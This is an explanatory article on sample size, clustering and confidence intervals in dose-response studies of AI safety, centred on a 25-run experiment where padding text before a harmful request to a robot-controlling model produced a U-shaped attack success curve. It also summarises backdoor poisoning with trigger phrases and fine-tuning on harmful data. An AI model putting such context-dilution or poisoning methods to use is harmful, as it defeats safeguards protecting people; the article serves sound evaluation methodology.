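# Sample size and noise in dose-response studies of AI model safety: when to believe a U-shaped curve

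## A U-shaped safety curve drawn from 25 runs

A dose-response study of AI safety changes one quantity, the dose, in steps and records how often attacks on a model succeed at each step, or dose level. The dose can be the amount of text before a harmful request, the pressure in a prompt, or the share of harmful examples in a model's training data. The design and its terms come from pharmacology and toxicology, where groups of patients or animals receive increasing amounts of a substance. People make decisions based on the shape of the resulting curve. A success rate that rises steadily with input length suggests that limiting the length would help, while one that falls before it rises suggests that some lengths protect the model. But chance can also change the shape of the curve, especially when each point is based on few attempts.

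Failure-First, a project that attacks the language models behind robots to find their weak points, published a compact example in 2026. It used five robot scenarios, in settings such as warehouses and surgery. Each prompt contained safety instructions, then harmless operational text, then a harmful request. Only the amount of harmless text changed, from zero to 15,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is very small by current standards. Each scenario ran once at each of five lengths, for a total of 25 runs.

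| Harmless text (tokens) | Successful attacks | Observed rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 80% | low, about 10–20% |
| 500 | 2 of 5 | 40% | low to medium |
| 2,000 | 2 of 5 | 40% | medium |
| 8,000 | 2 of 5 | 40% | high |
| 15,000 | 4 of 5 | 80% | very high |

The predicted rise came from an idea Failure-First had called the context half-life, the number of tokens of harmless text that halves the rate at which a model obeys its safety instructions. Failure-First guessed that this number was 4,000 to 8,000 for a model of this size, with obedience declining steadily up to that point. It had no experimental data behind the guess and relied on outside work on long inputs. Among other results, it cited NoLiMa, an Adobe Research benchmark on which 11 of 12 models fell below half of their baseline score at 32,000 tokens. NoLiMa measures how well models answer questions about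 a long text, but the experiment was meant to test whether they also stop refusing harmful requests.

### What the project concluded

After finding a U instead of a rise, Failure-First proposed that safety instructions have an "effective range" of context lengths. Within this range, the attack success rate is lower than both the rate with no added text and the rate at lengths where the instructions no longer fit into the model's input. Failure-First put the range for this model at roughly 250–500 to 4,000 tokens, but nobody had run the model at 250 or 4,000. The lower end is a guess between two dose levels, and the upper end comes from the model's context window, the 4,096 tokens it can read at once.

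The project explains each side of the U separately. With no added text, the model may not recognise the request as harmful, and a few hundred tokens about the robot's work make the danger clearer. Past 4,096 tokens, the beginning of the prompt drops out, including the safety instructions. The result at 8,000 tokens fits this explanation badly, because the instructions should already have dropped out there, yet the rate was still 40%. The whole right-hand side of the U therefore depends on the five runs at 15,000 tokens.

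The project also revised its theory to fit the curve. The half-life, as first defined, has no value on these data. If obedience is what remains after subtracting successful attacks, it started at 20%, and no dose halved it to 10%. Failure-First therefore proposed measuring the half-life from the bottom of the U, where obedience was highest, and also changed the starting value in a second risk model.

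The same document warns that the pattern may be noise and calls five runs per level "severely underpowered", meaning too few to detect the effect reliably. No difference between any two dose levels was statistically significant. Failure-First calls its own explanation a "post-hoc rationalization of a pattern that may not be real". It also notes that models below about 3 billion parameters comply with most harmful requests whatever the attack, so even a real U-shaped curve might not hold for larger models.

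The warnings matter because changing two verdicts at either end would turn the U into the shape the project had predicted or into its opposite. If two of the four successes at zero tokens had come out as failures, the counts would have been 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, a curve that never falls. If this had happened at 15,000 tokens instead, they would have been 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, a curve that never rises.

### The advice and the missing replication

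In a blog post for a wider audience, Failure-First repeated the caveats and called the results "hypothesis-generating", but then declared the directional finding "actionable". (The post's text gives the rate at 8,000 tokens as 80%, while its table gives 40%.) Failure-First told companies that deploy robots to track how much text their systems accumulate, test safety at several context lengths, repeat the safety instructions at intervals and reserve part of the context window for them. It said that adjusting safety instructions to the amount of context was "now a design requirement". Failure-First's internal ethics review, written before the results, had listed over-interpretation among the risks of the experiment.

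Most of that advice would be sensible without the experiment. A model cannot follow instructions that have dropped out of its input, and the size of the context window is enough to work out when this happens. But the claim that a robot is at special risk just after start-up, when little text has accumulated, and that a few hundred tokens of ordinary work make it safer, does depend on the U. The evidence for that claim is the difference between 4 of 5 and 2 of 5.

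Failure-First's analysis plan, fixed in advance, called for at least 50 runs and ideally 100, but the published experiment had only 25. The project promised an expansion with larger models in the second quarter of 2026. The follow-up would have used a 7-billion-parameter model with twice the context window, added dose levels at 250 and 1,000 tokens, and included a comparison with random text. Failure-First had also forecast, with high confidence, that an outside laboratory would replicate the predicted weakening of safety instructions by the third quarter.

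By early December 2026 neither had appeared. The project's list of posts, Failure-First's *Research findings*, includes no such result up to 17 May 2026. *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety* (Wedd, 2026), a draft paper on 231 models, leaves the results for this type of attack to a supplement and calls them preliminary. The paper also lists dilution of safety instructions among five ways safety measures can backfire, but gives no figures for it there. *Annual Research Report 2026* (Wedd, 2026) does not include the U among its findings from the project's 135,305 results. The report's rule is to make no claims from fewer than 20 samples. The 25 runs together would meet that minimum, but each point on the curve has fewer than 20.

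*Capability Does Not Imply Safety*, an earlier paper from the same project, Failure-First, described a U-shaped relation between a model's size and its safety, with some points based on seven runs or on one. When Failure-First later assembled 3,419 results from 44 models, the attack success rate was 36% for models under 2 billion parameters, 18% between 2 and 3 billion, and 35% between 7 and 12 billion. It then fell and rose twice more, so the larger dataset showed no single turning point. Some of this variation may come from which models happen to fall into each size group, since the 2-to-3-billion group held only three.

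### Rates, curves and chance

An attack goal is a harmful request or scenario that an attacker tries, and a run is one attempt at one goal at one dose level. The attack success rate is the share of runs, or of goals, that a judge marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. The two rates can differ widely, because an attacker who tries each goal ten times may fail on most runs and still succeed at least once on most goals. In the 25-run experiment they are the same, because each goal had one run at each level.

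The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Failure-First used a language model, which reads an answer, infers what instruction the answer was following and then decides whether the answer amounts to harmful compliance. The table shows "broad" rates, which count both partial and full compliance as success. Including partial compliance can raise the rate considerably. In a different test of the same small model, Wedd reported 65% for full compliance alone and 85% for the broad rate, from the same 20 runs.

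A monotonic curve may stay level in places, but it never both rises and falls. A U-shaped curve falls to a single turning point and then rises, while an inverted U rises and then falls. The parts on either side of the turning point are called the arms of the U.

None of these shapes can be read straight off a table of counts, because an observed rate is not a true rate. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. The true rate at a dose level is the share of successes that would emerge from endlessly many runs under the same conditions. An experiment with *n* runs gives only an estimate of it. If the runs are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

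C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose that the amount of text made no difference at all, and that the true rate at every level was 56%, the share of all 25 runs that succeeded. Five runs would then produce 2 successes 27% of the time and 4 successes 22% of the time. Nearly half of all sets of five would show one of the two counts in the table, although nothing about the model had changed between them. The typical distance between observed and true rate, the standard error, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At a true rate of 56% it comes to 22 percentage points for five runs and 5 points for a hundred.

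Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For 4 successes in 5 runs, a common method gives an interval from about 38% to 96%.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if some stated assumption, usually that there is no effect, were true. Many fields conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.52 for 4 of 5 against 2 of 5, so a gap of that size would not be surprising if the two true rates were equal.

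The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the rates are equal, because the experiment has low power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Suppose the true rates were 80% and 40%, a difference that any deployer would care about. With five independent runs at each of the two levels, Fisher's test would come out significant only about 14% of the time. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence for or against the U, despite its visible dip and lack of significant differences.

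### Why the shape matters

Many testers assume, without saying so, that the curve is monotonic. If the success rate only rises with the dose, the results at the lowest and highest levels set bounds for every level between them, and a system that holds up at the highest level is at least as safe at lower ones. According to Failure-First, most safety evaluations use one of two extremes, a bare prompt or a fully specified scenario.

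That shortcut fails when the U is real. Someone who tested only the two ends of the 25-run experiment would have found 80% at both, missed the 40% in the middle, and reported that the amount of context makes no difference and that the model is equally weak throughout. An inverted U is more dangerous, because both ends look safe and the weakness lies between them.

A U would also mean that, over part of the dose range, adding harmless text works as a defence, so a deployer might pad short prompts on purpose. If the U in these 25 runs is only noise, the padding doesn't help and uses up space in the context window. If the true curve is the steady rise that Failure-First initially expected, padding makes attacks easier.

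Choosing between those curves requires answering three questions. The first is whether the true rate is the same at every dose, with the points differing only by chance. If not, the second is whether the curve really changes direction or a steady rise or fall would explain the counts equally well. The third is whether the measured curve reflects the model at all, since text dropped from a long prompt, or a judge that errs more at some lengths than at others, can also produce a bend.

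## What counts as one independent observation

The standard errors of 22 percentage points for five runs and 5 points for a hundred assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about another's. Someone who wanted stronger evidence for the U in the 25-run experiment could run the same five robot scenarios 20 times at each context length. This would produce 100 runs per length, but the standard error could stay far above 5 points. If the model almost always obeys the harmful request in one scenario and almost always refuses it in another, later runs of each scenario mostly repeat the results of the first few.

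Results in such an experiment vary by chance for several reasons. Researchers test only a few of the many possible attack goals, and use one of many possible wordings for each. The model chooses its words partly at random. When the dose is the share of training data that is harmful, training adds more randomness, because some of the model's parameters start at random values and the examples are shown in random order. Repeating a run averages out only what changes between repetitions, so if the goal, wording or trained model stays the same, the variation due to that choice remains.

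### Differences between goals and luck within a goal

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separated the choice of questions from the randomness of the answers. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have asked. In a safety experiment, attack goals take the place of questions. Each goal has its own true success rate at a given dose, and a single run succeeds or fails by chance at that rate. With *n* goals and one run of each,

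variance of the mean = (variance between goals + average variance within a goal) / *n*.

The variance between goals measures how far apart their true rates are. The variance within a goal with true rate *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at 50% and zero for a goal that always succeeds or always fails. Running every goal *K* times and averaging the results divides the within-goal variance by *K* but leaves the between-goal variance unchanged, so reducing the noise from both requires more goals.

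Miller considers a case where the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between goals is then 1/12 and the average variance within a goal is 1/6, so *K* runs per goal multiply the variance of the mean by (1 + 2/*K*)/3 compared with one run. Two runs per goal cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so repeated runs can reduce it by at most 42%. With 100 runs in total, testing 100 goals once gives a more precise mean than testing 50 goals twice, which has a variance a third higher.

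The limit of two thirds depends on the even spread of rates. If every goal had a true rate of 50%, a repeat would be worth as much as a new goal. If the model always refused some requests and always obeyed the rest, repeats would add nothing. Refusals can be fairly close to this second case. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with verdicts based on repeated sampling. The two agreed 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words). Suppose that half of the goals usually succeed, half usually fail, and each goes its usual way in 90.3% of runs. Differences between goals would then make up 65% of the variance of a single run, and repeats could cut the variance of the mean by at most 35%.

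Whether to include the variance between goals depends on what the researcher wants to know. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, would leave it out only when testers care about exactly the questions asked, as in a driving theory test with published questions. Failure-First's advice to robot companies was meant for requests nobody had yet tried, so the calculation should include the variance from the choice of scenarios.

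Confidence intervals that leave out a source of variation can make results look much firmer than they are. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of those tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing recommends treating intervals based on reruns alone as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

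### The design effect

A short derivation shows how much repeated runs are worth. Let *v* be the variance of a single run and *r* the correlation between two runs of the same goal. In Miller's terms, *r* is the variance between goals divided by the total variance. The sum of *m* runs of one goal has variance *mv* from the runs themselves, plus *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* from the correlations between them. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

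(*v*/*m*) · [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

Averaging over several goals divides this variance by the number of goals. If all runs were independent, only *v*/*m* would remain, so clustering inflates the variance by the factor in square brackets. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

For five scenarios run 20 times each, with *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 runs are equivalent to about 9.5 independent ones. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points, instead of the 5 points calculated by treating all 100 runs as independent.

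| Runs of each of 5 scenarios | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 9.9 |

As the number of repeats grows, the effective number of independent runs approaches a limit equal to the number of goals divided by *r*, which here is 10. Running ten scenarios ten times each also takes 100 runs, but these are equivalent to 18 independent runs.

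The same problem arises when different questions resemble one another. For Anthropic models on three tests, Miller compared naive standard errors, which treat all questions as independent, with clustered ones, which allow for related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Collections of attacks often have this structure, with one request placed in many templates or one template reused for many requests.

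One remedy is to resample whole groups. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data thousands of times, and for clustered data it should draw a goal together with all its runs. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software that does this. (Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold figure to repeated answers to the same question, but it came from related questions about the same passage.)

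Newer measurements show that runs share more than goals. Messing examined 141 answers that four models gave to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three other models judge them. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, differences between items for 20.8%, and disagreements between judges over particular items for 16.7%. Rerunning the same judge on the same answer contributed less than 0.5%. In this safety data and a second test on political content, naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

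More data can even make the reported interval less trustworthy. In a simulation, Messing used one judge model and one set of instructions on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. The nominal 95% intervals covered the average over all judges and instructions reasonably well at 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time at 2,000, because they had narrowed around the average for that one judge and wording.

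These figures describe the level of a score, but a dose-response study looks at the shape of a curve. A judge that is equally strict at every dose moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

Prompt wording usually matters less, with occasional large exceptions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in the average. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut short. Messing excluded it, but counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

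Researchers who add harmless text to a prompt need several texts of each length to separate the effect of length from the effect of the text. If every run at 500 tokens contains the same 500 tokens, the experiment has tested only one text at that length, and any peculiarity of that text affects every run.

### The same goals at every dose

The design effect applies to the average at one dose, but the shape of a curve depends on differences between doses. If researchers use the same goals at every dose, a goal that is easy throughout raises all the points equally and drops out of the comparison. This is a paired design. For *n* goals with *m* runs each at both doses, the variance of the difference between two doses is

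[variance between goals in the size of the change + (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/*m*] / *n*,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the average variances within a goal at the two doses. The original differences between goals have disappeared from the formula. What remains, however many runs there are, is the extent to which the dose affects some goals more than others.

The five scenarios with *r* = 0.5 show how much this matters. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two doses when the average success rate is about 50% at both.

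| Goals used at the two doses | 20 runs per goal at each dose | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five different goals at each dose | 23 points | 22 points |
| Same five goals, all changing equally | 5 points | 0 points |
| Same five goals, changes varying with a standard deviation of 20 points | 10 points | 9 points |

Repeats help as much as a naive calculation suggests in the middle row, but in the last row they soon stop helping, and only more goals would improve the estimate. With five goals, researchers also have only five changes from which to judge how much the changes vary, so a 95% confidence interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. In the last row, that is about 28 points either way after 200 runs.

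Wang's measurements, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models, suggest that pairing and repetition work best together. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a difference between two models typically had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped so much because randomness in the answers outweighed differences between questions in most of the paired comparisons. Wang studied tests with correct answers, so it is an open question whether refusals follow the same pattern.

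In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. One test measured whether the models declined resources or powers beyond what a task required. It had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and every model answered each wording twice. A comparison between two doses therefore had 360 pairs of replies, but Kaplan counted the 30 questions as the independent units.

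The design effects for these paired comparisons ranged from 0.9 to 3.0, so in the worst case the 360 pairs carried as much information as about 120 independent ones. They were largest where the dose had the strongest effect. At 100% harmful answers, Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off gave the safe answer 43 points less often than after training on correct advice alone, and the design effect was 3.0. With reasoning on and 75% harmful answers, the rate of safe answers hardly changed and the design effect was 0.9. The formula predicts this pattern, because the effect can vary between questions only if there is an effect. This variation between questions made up at most 25% of the variability of a single comparison, but replies to the same question share much of it, so it doesn't average out across the twelve replies.

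Image generators can also respond unevenly. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on image collections containing between 0 and 9.6% unsafe images. Larger shares led to more nudity and sexual content in the output, while hateful images and images of self-harm showed no consistent trend. A different mix of prompts would therefore change the overall curve, even with the same models.

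Pairing the runs by scenario doesn't make the 25-run experiment convincing. Between zero and 500 tokens, the number of successes fell from four to two. Either two scenarios switched from success to failure, or three did and one switched the other way. Only these switches count in a paired test, because scenarios with the same outcome at both lengths give no information about the direction of change. If the added text had no effect, a switch in either direction would be equally likely. The p-value is then 0.5 in the first case and about 0.63 in the second, not meaningfully better than the 0.52 from the unpaired test.

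### When the dose is in the training data

An experiment on training data needs a different count. All test runs at one dose may come from a single trained model, in which case they share whatever luck went into its training. A thousand blood samples from one treated rat would measure that rat very precisely and leave open how other rats respond. For a dose applied in training, the trained model is the rat. The variance of the result at each dose gains a further term,

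variance between training runs / number of trained models,

which no number of test prompts can reduce.

Suppose that about 20% of outputs are unsafe, and that this rate varies between models trained at the same dose with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Testing one model on 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 2.0 points, and testing it on a million prompts would still give 2.0. Testing three models on 1,000 prompts each lowers the standard error to 1.4 points with less than a third of the testing, but requires three times as much training.

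A significance test across prompts can show that two particular models differ, but not whether the dose caused the difference. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. If the seed had no effect, about 5% of these pairs should differ significantly at the usual threshold. On the question-answering test NQ, more did. With one model per dose, a difference caused by the seed would look like an effect of the dose.

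In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each model. The unsafe share was 16.6% with no unsafe training images, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points, but this measures variation between images from the same model, not variation between training runs. All the main models were trained with the same seed, but this does not guarantee that chance effects cancel between doses, because the same random choices act on different data.

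Friedrich and colleagues checked this by training with a second seed at 0, 1.2 and 9.6%, and the results matched the first within 0.4 points. That is good evidence that training luck had little effect here, but three pairs are too few to measure it precisely. If the variation follows a normal distribution, differences of that size are still compatible with a standard deviation of up to about 1 point between training runs. The rise of nearly 10 points from the lowest dose to the highest is far too large for such luck to explain. Luck could explain the last step, from 25.5% to 26.4%, and the repeated doses did not include 5%. The flattening is well supported, but these data can't settle whether the curve is still rising slightly at the end or has begun to fall.

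Later snapshots of the same training run do not count as additional models either. At a dose of 0.6%, every snapshot between 112,500 and 200,000 training steps gave an unsafe share between 18.0% and 18.9%. The run had therefore settled, but another run at the same dose might have settled at a different share.

How much results vary between training runs also depends on what researchers measure. Kaplan repeated three of the training runs with a second seed, but most doses had only one run. At 100% harmful data, Qwen's safe-answer rate fell by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with the other. Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 30.6 and 25.3 points, a difference still within the margin of error. Kaplan also measured traits such as power-seeking from the models' internal activity. On some traits, two seeds differed by about 20% of the full effect of the harmful data, whereas choosing different test prompts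 changed the readings by only 1 to 3%. An error bar based on prompts alone would therefore have been far too narrow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, went further in repeating the training itself. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

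The study tested the models on 300 prompts and measured how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 on its scale meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the average increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed. Three seeds are enough to establish an effect this large.

Three seeds would be much less useful for finding a shallow dip. The shaded bands in the study's graphs run from the lowest to the highest of the three seeds. A fourth model would fall outside the band half the time, because any of the four is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. A 95% confidence interval for the average of three models extends about 2.5 times their standard deviation in each direction, compared with about 1.2 times for five models. Souly and colleagues did use five training runs per point, and highlighted the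 median, in experiments that added poisoned examples in a later stage of training that needs less compute.

Souly and colleagues were also cautious about interpreting the shape of their curves. In a separate experiment, they continued training on clean data to see how quickly the effect of the poison faded. The method of poisoning seemed to matter, but one curve dropped faster than another and later ended up above it. With only three such data points, they declined to draw a conclusion about what caused the difference.

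### Why temperature zero does not help

At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most probable next word, so repeated runs of the same goal return the same answer and add no information. This setting removes only the randomness within a goal. Results can still vary with the choice of goals, the wording and the training run.

Lowering the temperature can also turn randomness in the answers into variance between questions. Miller considers true-or-false questions that the model answers in a single word, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, every rate above 50% becomes 100% and every rate below 50% becomes 0%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run per question is as noisy as before, but averaging repeated runs of the same question no longer reduces the noise. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning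 about computer code. Differences between questions caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.2, and randomness in the answers caused most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

The average can shift as well. In another of Miller's examples, the success rates are spread evenly between one third and 100%, and setting the temperature to zero raises the average from 67% to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting.

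Answers are not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature zero agreed with repeated sampling 98.7% of the time. Agreement was much lower at higher temperatures, but even at zero the verdict changed on some requests.

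The all-or-nothing answers can create a shape of their own in a dose-response curve. Suppose the chance that a one-word answer is harmful is 52%, 48%, 47%, 49% and 53% at five successive doses, a range of 6 points. At temperature zero, the answer is harmful at the first and last doses and harmless at the three between them, which makes a U. If the answers are fully repeatable, a hundred more runs will produce the same U.

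## What five runs per dose can show

In the 25-run experiment, each point on the curve comes from five runs, each with a different attack goal. If these goals were a random sample of the harmful requests a robot might receive, the five runs would be independent observations. Even then, five observations are consistent with very different true rates, and five noisy points often form a U by chance.

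### An interval for each point

Textbooks usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for a success rate from the observed rate *p̂* and the number of runs *n*:

*p̂* ± 1.96 · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve, and five results are too few for that approximation to be reliable. For 4 successes in 5 runs, the formula gives a range from 45% to 115%. For 0 or 5 successes, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies certainty that the attack never works or always works. Such results are common. If an attack truly works 80% of the time, about a third of all sets of five runs will contain only successes.

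The collapse happens because the formula uses the observed rate to calculate the standard error. The statistician Edwin Wilson avoided this in 1927 by testing every possible true rate *p* in turn and calculating the standard error from *p* itself. Wilson's interval contains each *p* that satisfies

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² · *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96.

Solving this quadratic inequality gives the two ends of the interval:

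[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The middle of the interval lies closer to 50% than the observed rate does, and the ends never go below 0 or above 100%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which true rates are plausible before seeing the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then after *k* successes in *n* runs their plausibility follows a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution, whose height at *p* is proportional to *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). Cutting off 2.5% of the distribution at each end leaves a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

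The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial formula directly. Its upper end is the true rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the true rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have that probability.

| Successes | Textbook | Wilson | Beta posterior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 43% | 0 to 46% | 0 to 52% |
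| 2 of 5 | −3 to 83% | 12 to 77% | 12 to 78% | 5 to 85% |
| 4 of 5 | 45 to 115% | 38 to 96% | 36 to 96% | 28 to 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 100 to 100% | 57 to 100% | 54 to 100% | 48 to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

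In small samples, the textbook intervals contained the true rate much less often than their stated rate, and even at 100 questions the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly. After 5 successes in 5 runs, every resample consists of successes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. The coverage of Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated rate at every sample size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so they contained the true rate more often than the stated rate.

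Assuming the same even spread of true rates, we can calculate exactly how often an interval contains the true rate for any number of runs. The textbook 95% interval contains it 50% of the time with three runs, 64% with five and 77% with ten. Wilson's interval contains it about 96% of the time with either three or five runs.

This set-up favours the Beta interval, because its prior matches the way the simulation chose its true rates. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulation with true rates concentrated in the middle or near one end, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples but improved quickly as the samples grew. In safety tests, an interval that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow.

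They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian intervals for comparisons. They don't name a sample size at which the textbook formula becomes safe, because the better methods work just as well in large samples and the slowest calculation in their tests took 200 milliseconds. They also warn against trying to fix the textbook method with the larger multipliers of the *t* distribution. In comparisons of two models, this improved coverage in small samples, but the intervals could be more than 100 percentage points wide.

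In simulations with groups of related questions, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also gave poor coverage when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping came close to the target coverage at every sample size. Ignoring the groups can make an interval too wide or too narrow. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites an example from programming tests with repeated runs, in which an interval that pooled all the runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for the problems tested and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

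### What the five intervals allow

Failure-First used Wilson intervals, which avoid the defects of the textbook formula. The intervals run from 38% to 96% at the two ends of the curve and from 12% to 77% at the three levels between. The 25 runs are therefore compatible with a flat curve at any rate from 38% to 77%, a steady rise from 40% to 95%, or a U far deeper than the observed one, dropping from 95% to 15% and climbing back to 95%.

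The intervals do count against part of the original prediction. Failure-First expected a rate of 10 to 20% with no added text, which is well below the interval for 4 of 5. If the true rate were 20%, five independent runs would produce four or more successes only 0.7% of the time. Five runs can therefore expose a prediction that is wrong by 60 percentage points, though the predicted rise is still possible if the curve starts higher.

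If each of the five intervals has a 95% chance of containing its true rate and the errors are independent, the chance that all five do is only 77%. Using 99% intervals raises that chance to about 95%, but the interval for a result of 4 out of 5 then extends from 28% to 98%.

### What zero successes rule out

A dose level with no successful attacks is tempting to read as a safe zone. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

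*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 runs without a success, the bound is 3%. The rule is too crude for very small samples, where the exact formula gives 14% for 20 runs and 45% for five. (The Clopper–Pearson figure of 52% is higher because that interval reserves half of its 5% error for the other side.)

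If the attack had succeeded in 0 of 5 runs instead of 2 at the bottom of Failure-First's U, that dose would have looked much safer, but a true success rate of 40% would still have been plausible. An attack that works 40% of the time fails five times in a row about 8% of the time.

The same limit applies to large safety tests, at lower rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection of harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand would pass such a test 59% of the time. The bound also holds only if the prompts are independent. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial.

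Kaur also calculates how far zero harmful answers in 520 should shift belief between two possible rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A study of rare failures could therefore find zeros at every dose even if the true rate halved and then doubled again along the curve.

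### Why overlapping intervals do not prove equality

Failure-First mentions that all of its Wilson intervals overlap. This is a fair warning that the data can distinguish little, but overlap is a poor test of whether two rates differ. Suppose two independent observed rates have the same standard error *s*. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the rates are 2 × 1.96*s* = 3.92*s* apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 · *s*, because independent errors partly cancel, so the difference becomes statistically significant at 1.96 × √2 · *s* = 2.77*s*. A difference between 2.77*s* and 3.92*s* is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

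For example, 50 successes in 100 runs give a Wilson interval from 40% to 60%, and 35 in 100 give one from 26% to 45%. The intervals overlap, yet the usual test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03. Overlap is an even less reliable guide in a paired design.

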